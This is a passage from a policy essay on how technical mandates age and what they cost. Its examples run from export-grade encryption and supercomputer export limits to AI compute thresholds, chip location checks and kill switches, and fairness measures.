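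In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw involving the weak mode. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade encryption. A week later the sites still at risk included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A scan for Logjam, a related flaw, found a second export-grade mode on 8.4% of the most popular secure sites, or about 45,000. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same built-in number, which many versions of the Apache web server software contained. University researchers could now break the keys, a task that had once taken an intelligence agency.

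Owners fixed the problem quickly once they knew about it. The affected share fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, and Threatpost later quoted one of the researchers as saying that about 1% of servers still had the mode involved in Logjam.

In this case the government had changed the law in good time, but the mechanism remained in place. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, explains why this is likely to happen with any rule built into software. The software keeps enforcing the rule until somebody rewrites it, and engineers often copy old design choices into the replacement. A mandate should therefore name somebody to remove the feature when the law no longer requires it. Limits built into AI chips will disappear as owners scrap the chips, but the code for a location check or a licence could easily be carried over to the next generation of chips.

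### A supercomputer limit that kept moving

The limit on supercomputer exports had almost the opposite problem, because presidents changed it often. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to send anything above the limit to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary business computers kept catching up with the limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold (*Export Controls*, 2002).

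| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over those six years the limit doubled about every 15 months, but it still fell behind what people could build by linking ordinary computers together. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a government advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of freely available machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit set 15 months later was less than half of that. The limit probably still caused buyers some trouble, because clusters were harder to run than a single large machine, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that the two were not equivalent.

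The January 2002 increase went too far in the other direction. An industry group had asked for it, and the White House told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling computers at the new level. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to. The law also required the president to assess the computers' military uses and the effect on national security, and the White House had done neither properly.

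Raising the limit saved officials a lot of work. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the 1996 revision, according to a summary of GAO's *Export Controls*. But exporters took over screening their own customers, and the information they sent the government was incomplete.

The unit proved much harder to change than the number. Government experts told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was outdated because it did not account for new processor designs or for clusters. By 2006, when GAO published *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, officials had replaced it with weighted teraflops. AI regulators may have the same difficulty. Training compute is becoming a weaker proxy for what a model can do, but replacing FLOP would require agreement on a better measure, whereas raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 takes one decision.

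### A storage rule from the age of the CD

In 1997 the SEC began letting brokers keep their records on optical disks. SEC (1997) describes a laser burning a pattern into a metallic film, which nobody could then rewrite or erase. This relaxed the rules at the time by giving brokers an alternative to paper and microfilm. The rule was meant to stop brokers from altering evidence, but it specified a kind of storage instead of stating that aim.

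In 2003, the SEC interpreted the wording broadly to allow ordinary disks with software that blocked changes. It didn't accept a different approach until October 2022, when its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) allowed brokers to use systems that permit changes, provided the original record can be reconstructed after someone alters or deletes it. Brokers who had already bought write-once storage could keep using it.

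For 25 years, the rule excluded an approach that many firms came to prefer. SEC chair Gary Gensler noted in the *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* that firms with an audit trail for their everyday records would no longer need a separate write-once set for compliance. The outdated rule did fairly little harm. The records stayed safe and firms paid for some unnecessary copies, whereas the leftover encryption modes put the public at risk.

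### How fast does a compute threshold age?

A training-compute threshold ages both because the largest training runs grow and because developers learn to do more with less compute.

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold equal to the largest training run of the day and consider it selective for as long as it is at least a tenth of the largest run. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the threshold falls to 1/k of it after t years:

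t = log k / log g

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate (g = 5), a tenfold increase (k = 10) takes t = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

The same formula works for efficiency. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year. If so, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two.

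| What changes | Annual rate | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run grows | 4 times | 20 months |
| | 5 times | 17 months |
| | 6 times | 15 months |
| Compute needed for the same capability falls | 2 times | 40 months |
| | 10 times | 12 months |
| | 50 times | 7 months |

The ranges are Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth and Ho's 80% interval for efficiency. Ho's interval is very wide because developers rarely publish the necessary data, and he warns that his best guess might change from day to day.

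Both state thresholds were outdated almost as soon as they became law. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the 10^26 that California and New York use. At the long-run growth rate, the largest training run would have reached 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, by about December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The real date may be later, since Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

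The two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. A regulator would have to multiply the threshold by five every year to keep it at a tenth of the largest training run, but divide it by ten to keep catching everything as capable as today's models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, describes the same dilemma, noting that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks, although GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to supervise the most advanced models or every model above some level of danger, because no single threshold will do both for long.

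Some lawmakers have looked for a threshold that adjusts itself. Hyperdimensional points out that the $100 million cost test in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have risen in compute terms as computing got cheaper. But it would have risen far too slowly to keep up with frontier models. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a cost threshold set at the frontier would fall to a tenth of frontier training costs in about 22 months, only five months later than the equivalent for a compute threshold.

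### Letting officials change the details

The quickest way to update a law is to let officials do it, but this helps little if they don't use the power. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. The threshold has not changed since the Act passed, and the EU's legislators amended the Act itself in 2026 before the Commission had used this power.

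US presidents used a similar power over supercomputers about once a year, and this weakened accountability. GAO found the justifications for the 2002 change inadequate, as it had for earlier ones, and the departments had not acted on its previous recommendations. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the executive branch to comply fully with the law before changing the limit again. That seems a sensible condition for AI thresholds too. Frequent changes also make planning harder for companies, as Nvidia found with the H800.

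Codes of practice move technical details out of the law. The AI Act has produced two so far, one for general-purpose models in July 2025 and one for labelling in June 2026. The labelling code contains the requirement to watermark text of more than 200 tokens, so its drafters could lower that threshold without asking Parliament if detectors improve. Both codes are too new to show whether revision will be quick. A company that signs a code gets a fairly clear way to comply, while non-signatories have less certainty. Companies also help to draft the codes, which brings in expertise but gives them influence over their own obligations.

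### Reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions, including that of a frontier model, to the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend updates. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the process has no track record yet. Developers get a good deal of certainty, because the definitions stay the same until the legislature passes a new law. But the legislature can ignore the recommendations, and the largest training run could grow fivefold between annual reviews.

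A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires unless they renew it. Congress has used such clauses many times, especially in national-security law, with mixed results. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which supplied the authority for the supercomputer limits, expired in 1994. Congress revived it in 2000, let it expire again in 2001 and did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. For most of those 24 years, presidents kept the controls in force under powers that Congress had intended for emergencies, and the expiry date did not force a timely review.

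Sunset clauses also suit some mandates better than others. A company can stop reporting as soon as the duty expires, but a chip designer may be reluctant to spend years on a new security feature if the requirement could lapse before the chip goes on sale. Putting an expiry date on one number in a law, such as a compute threshold, would be less disruptive than putting one on the whole law.

### Rules that move with the technology

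A threshold defined relative to the most advanced models does not need regular updates. No major AI law has a numerical threshold of this kind, but the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is similar. It refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models and uses 10^25 FLOP only as a presumption. Because that number stays fixed while the most advanced models improve, it matches the definition less closely every year.

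Energy regulators have more experience with setting targets that change with the technology. Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has set efficiency targets for about 30 categories of product, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Each target is roughly the efficiency of the best product in the category, and each manufacturer's products must reach it on average some years later. Manufacturers can plan because officials announce each target years ahead, and officials can buy the best refrigerator and test it. A threshold based on undisclosed training runs would have neither advantage.

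The other option is to require a result and leave the technique open, as the SEC did in 2022. The EU's nudification ban and its labelling rule already work this way. Such a requirement can stay current for decades because what counts as "adequate", for example, becomes stricter as the available tools improve.

Requiring a result rather than a particular technology makes it less certain what the law demands today. Almada gives the example of the AI Act's requirement, then still a proposal, that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate. One designer might build the most accurate system possible, while another might accept lower accuracy to make the system easier for users to understand. Both could comply, so in practice unelected designers decide what the requirement means. Regulators also have to test results, and companies can cheat on tests they can predict, as Volkswagen did with its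 diesel emissions.

Lawmakers can combine these devices so that only the statute needs to last for decades. For a watermark, the statute could require that ordinary editing not remove the mark, a code could list the edits to test, and officials could update the pass rate each year and publish their reasons.

### Conduct standards age too

Conduct standards can also go out of date, so ossification is not always a reason to prefer them. The White House commitments of 2023 applied mainly to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. That threshold once covered only a handful of future systems, but small models now exceed it.

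US privacy law has an older example. In 1986 Congress assumed that people would not leave emails on a company's server for long, so it let investigators obtain messages more than 180 days old without a search warrant. Cheap storage made that assumption false, but the provision is still law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and the large email companies have since insisted on one.

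The court could correct an outdated standard because the people who apply it can be told to apply it differently. No judge could have switched off the export-grade modes in thousands of web servers. But the owners of those servers removed most of the weak modes soon after the flaw became public, while Congress has left the email provision in place for 40 years. A mechanism that somebody can update remotely may be easier to correct than a statute.

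### Mandates that speed up invention

A technical mandate can also change the technology instead of falling behind it. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90% within five years. No production car could do this, and the carmakers said they could not meet the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year and set weaker interim limits, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins a converter, so filling stations had to start selling unleaded petrol. This helped cut the average American's blood lead level by more than three-quarters between 1976 and 1991.

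Congress had set a limit on pollution without mentioning converters, so engineers were free to improve on the first versions. Congress also had to accept further delays, and the full limit for carbon monoxide did not apply until the 1981 models.

Regulators can also demand too much too soon. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003. The state dropped the early targets in 1996 because batteries were not good enough. The rule did encourage research into electric cars, but the cars reached 10% of sales about two decades later than planned.

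The catalytic converter succeeded partly because chemists already understood how it worked, carmakers could spread its cost over millions of cars, and anyone could measure what came out of the exhaust. Location checks on AI chips have similar advantages, since engineers have demonstrated the method and an inspector can compare the result with a chip's actual location. A deadline might well lead to better checks. A requirement that frontier models be safe by 2030 would be much less likely to work, because nobody yet knows how to achieve or measure that safety.

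## What is lost when a rule becomes a mechanism?

A mechanism can work as planned, stay up to date and still take something valuable from the people it controls. After drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, the British government extended the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, uses the incident to contrast these two kinds of control. A drone's owner who is subject to a rule ought to stay away from the runway but could still fly there, whereas if the drone cannot fly near runways, what he thinks he ought to do has no effect on whether it flies there.

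### The freedom to disobey

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, understands human dignity as the capacity to do the right thing freely and for the right reason. A shopper who physically cannot leave with unpaid goods has no chance to be honest. Brownsword borrows an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an ancient Athens whose laws steer citizens so smoothly that they almost never do wrong. These Athenians cannot explain why their behaviour is good, so Brownsword does not count them as moral agents.

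People sometimes need to break a bad rule. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad despite US export limits. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, because the limits on software did not apply to books. This defiance, along with several lawsuits, helped to discredit the limits before the government relaxed them. If every computer had blocked strong encryption, Zimmermann could not have challenged the limits this way.

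Turning a rule into a mechanism also makes exceptions harder to get. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators write laws assuming that officials will sometimes be lenient. A police officer may overlook a driver who edges through a red light to let an ambulance pass, but an automated camera system would detect the car, look up its owner and send a fine regardless of the driver's reason.

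Americans have been willing to give up a lot of safety for such freedoms. The US Department of Transportation estimated that the seat-belt interlock of the 1970s would save 7,000 lives a year, according to a history that Brownsword cites. Congress abolished it anyway, partly because many members saw the car as a private space.

How far this objection applies to AI depends on who loses the choice. It has little force when a mechanism stops a shell company from smuggling chips, because the company loses little dignity. It has more force when a nurse with a good reason asks a chatbot about lethal doses and a filter refuses all such questions, because the nurse has no one to explain that reason to.

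Leaving people free to disobey a rule can also harm others. Nvidia's chief executive admitted to senators that its chips were being smuggled but, as Mollman reports, maintained that the company had complied with export controls. If both statements are true, Nvidia's compliance did not stop the smuggling, because other people in the supply chain chose to disobey. Anyone those chips are later used against will have had no say in that choice.

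Ződi and Bódig (2025) answer Brownsword differently in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, arguing that a mechanism moves legal duties to other people instead of abolishing them. A driver may have no choice about a built-in speed limit, but the carmaker has a duty to install it, and officials have duties when they write the requirement. This is a good reply to predictions that code will replace law, but it offers less to the person the mechanism constrains. Nvidia could challenge a chip mandate in a US court, but a Malaysian data centre whose chips had stopped working would find that much harder.

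Brownsword does not want to ban such mechanisms, and suggests conditions that would make them more acceptable. Several would suit AI:

- A person can appeal to a human against a decision that blocks or excludes them.
- The public debates the mechanism before it goes into use, and may decide that it needs a human override or must be reversible.
- The mechanism restricts no more than the equivalent rule would.
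- People know that it is there, and nobody punishes them for using an option that they reasonably took to be lawful because it was available.

Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and recommend that a government that automates one of these stages deliberately keep human judgment in the others. A location check that alerts an investigator meets this test, but a chip that detects its own location, classifies its owner as a smuggler and shuts down does not, because it automates all three stages.

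The objection also weakens as the possible harm grows. Brownsword ranks the conditions people need to exist and to act freely and morally above a community's other values. He accepts that technology may be the right way to protect those conditions where rules cannot. Someone who thinks an AI system could cause a catastrophe can therefore accept his argument and still support a hard limit on that system. But he warns that a failed technological measure could make the danger worse, and that a successful one could leave people with less room to act freely.

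### Engineers who end up writing the law

A mechanism needs exact instructions, and Almada argues that writing them turns software designers into rule-makers. Voters can remove a legislator, and agencies often have to consult the public before they issue a rule, but an engineer at a private company faces neither check.

Even a speed limit leaves much to decide when it is turned into software. Hartzog, Conti and two colleagues showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment they presented at a Stanford conference (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers worked separately on software to issue mock tickets for the same hour-long commute, using the car's recorded speeds and the legal limits, and their results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. A programmer has to decide,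 for example, whether one mile an hour over the limit counts, and whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds. Results varied less, but still varied, in a subgroup that worked from a specification that had gone through legal review.

The engineers who write a location check for chips would face similar choices about seemingly technical details that determine whom officials investigate. If the software reports a chip after one missed reply, it will flag many honest owners with poor connections, but if it waits for ten, a smuggler gains time.

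Officials can make such decisions themselves, publish them and invite objections. Some scholars think software could make enforcement less arbitrary, because an official may treat some people more harshly than others. Almada answers that this only replaces officials' arbitrary decisions with designers' arbitrary decisions. Anyone can challenge a published cutoff, which they can't do with an inspector's private habits, but a secret cutoff may be worse than either.

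Almada wants to keep regulation by design and reduce its risks. He suggests requiring software to be modular, so that engineers can change one part without rebuilding the rest, and to produce automatic records that help them trace faults. Regulators could also recall systems that nobody can repair.

### Words that lawmakers leave vague on purpose

Nobody can list in advance every way of being careless, so courts often judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done. Rules about how AI systems treat people often need open-ended terms like "reasonable", though rules about chip exports rarely do.

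In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) wants to turn more law into code but acknowledges that some legal vagueness is deliberate. His example of success is tax software, which works because its inputs are mostly dates and amounts and its reasoning is mostly arithmetic. People who cheat usually do so by putting a payment in the wrong category, before the software calculates anything.

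Other sentences are much harder to convert into logic. A standard example is the rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The full logical version needs separate symbols for each person, each time, wearing a tie, not wearing one, being blond and leaving. Wiles concludes that no lawyer will ever write such a formula.

In one test, GPT-4 translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule, and two of those put duties on the wrong people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. This type of error is still a concern because users who would notice a crash may not notice software enforcing the wrong duty.

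Current AI models offer a way round the translation problem because they can apply a word like "reasonable" directly to the facts of a case. Almada's example is a hate speech filter, which has to recognise jokes and protest and keep up with changing attitudes. A good language model can handle much more of that context than the fixed filters he had in mind. This weakens the objection considerably, but it means the model does the work of a judge. Judges have to give reasons in public and a higher court can overrule them, while a model's written reasons may not explain what it did. A person who loses their account or benefits because of such a model should be able to appeal to a human.

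### Access built for the police

A mechanism that gives a government access may also give access to others. The usual example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data that police could use to decrypt the conversation if they had obtained both halves of the key.

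In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to bypass the police access built into the Clipper chip. Each call included a block of data that police needed to decrypt it, and the receiving chip checked this block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one. The call would then be encrypted, but the police could not read it.

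Blaze's method let users keep the police out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US group that opposes encryption backdoors, wrongly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people can defeat a required feature than that intruders can exploit one. The chip also had little chance to fail in other ways, because only one commercial phone ever contained it.

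Wiretap systems are a stronger warning. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month the FBI said the intruders had copied some information covered by such orders. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception features in Vodafone's equipment to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

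The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies this history to the original version of the Chip Security Act. It points out that the same chips would go into American government, military and business systems, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check might learn where those systems are. If the chips also had a kill switch, an attacker might be able to turn them off, which could endanger lives in hospitals. Old chips could keep such a flaw for years after the law changed.

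The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a ping cannot read a chip's data or affect its work, and that the software would be open about its purpose, unlike Clipper's secret algorithm. These differences matter. Wiretap equipment copies private conversations, which are valuable to an intruder, while a location check handles only a signature and a time. The group also says the chip's owner would control the software. That protects honest owners but also lets a smuggler switch the software off.

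The risk depends mainly on whether the mechanism reports or disables:

| Mechanism | What an intruder might gain | What an error might do to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Rough locations, or a way into the system if the software has a flaw | Start an inquiry |
| Central register of chips | A map of data centres and their users | Start an inquiry |
| Expiring licence | The power to license smuggled chips or block renewals | Slow or stop the chips |
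| Remote kill switch | The power to stop chips in many countries at once | Stop the chips and everything that relies on them |

A central register probably deserves more attention than the ping itself, because it would give a hostile government a useful list of targets. Officials should therefore record only approximate locations and leave sensitive sites to inspectors. Publishing the design would let outside researchers look for flaws before criminals find them. Congress could also ban kill switches outright, which the bill does not do.

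### Will foreign buyers trust the chips?

A country can lose customers over a mechanism that does not yet exist. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking, although the Chip Security Act was still a bill. Nvidia denied the allegation and published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

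The regulator published no proof of a backdoor. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may have been partly a pretext. But a real tracking requirement would make the accusation more believable in other countries, where American companies have much more to lose because the US government lets them sell their best chips.

Ordinary rules can drive buyers away too. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. A European manufacturer responded by marketing satellites without the restricted American parts, and several customers launched them on Chinese rockets.

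The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks on chips could help exports. If officials cannot tell where chips go, they must either restrict sales to whole regions, which encourages those regions to look for other suppliers, or tolerate smuggling. With a reliable check, they could approve more sales to honest buyers. This is plausible, but only if the government relaxes other restrictions in return.

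For now, most buyers have few alternatives to Nvidia, since Huawei produces much less computing power. They would probably accept a check that only reports a chip's rough location, especially if an independent body in their own country ran the servers. They would have a much better reason to pay more for a worse chip if a foreign power could turn off their national health service's computers.

### Harms that no sensor can measure

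Companies tend to spend their compliance budgets on whatever officials check. If officials check only what a machine can measure, other duties may get less attention. Before the EU's AI Act became law, Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that no numerical test can capture fairness or trustworthiness, partly because a system trained on representative data can become biased later as the population changes. It also argued that fair AI may require changes to the organisations that use it, which no technical feature can make.

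Reasonable measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose a bank's AI system flags loan applicants it predicts will default. The bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and people in group A are more likely to default, perhaps because they have lower incomes. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
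| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 20% | 5% |

The system is equally accurate for both groups by the two measures the bank chose. Yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan. The general formula is:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

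Suppose a lender's software flags borrowers it predicts will default, and one group of borrowers defaults more often than another. If the software catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct, it must wrongly flag a different share of reliable borrowers in each group, unless its flags are never wrong. Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers published versions of this result in 2016, during a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending. An engineer could build one kind of equality into the software, but somebody would still have to decide which kind the law should protect.

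Dignity is even harder to measure. Brownsword mentions Ernest Quintana, a patient in a Californian hospital, whose family were shocked when a doctor on a robot's video screen told him that he would soon die. A log could record whether a person was in the room, but not whether the hospital had treated Quintana with respect.

Measurements can still help when officials use them as evidence rather than as the whole test. Under US guidelines from 1978, officials treated a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate was less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The employer could then try to show that the job justified the process. Officials used the ratio to choose which processes to investigate, but people still decided whether the employer had discriminated.

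### Where a conduct standard is the better tool

For several harms, an engineered constraint can provide evidence but should not replace the conduct standard:

- *Discrimination in hiring, lending or public services.* Whether a difference between groups is justified depends on the job or service, and the people affected need a way to argue their case.
- *Manipulative or degrading treatment.* A companion chatbot might encourage a lonely person to talk to friends or to depend on the chatbot, using similar words for both. The company's purpose and the effect on that person matter more than any phrase a filter could block.
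- *Careless decisions about powerful models.* Each release or experiment raises different risks, so a fixed checklist will omit some of them. A regulator can ask whether the developer took reasonable care, given what it knew.
- *Misleading claims about safety.* A statement can be literally accurate and still deceive people through what it leaves out.

These standards need stronger enforcement than the voluntary pledges had. A regulator must be able to demand records, interview staff and impose a penalty larger than the company's gain from a violation. Victims need a realistic way to sue, which may require the company to explain its system's decision, since a rejected applicant cannot see how the system works. The regulator must also be able to block a release that could cause harm too large for any company to pay for.
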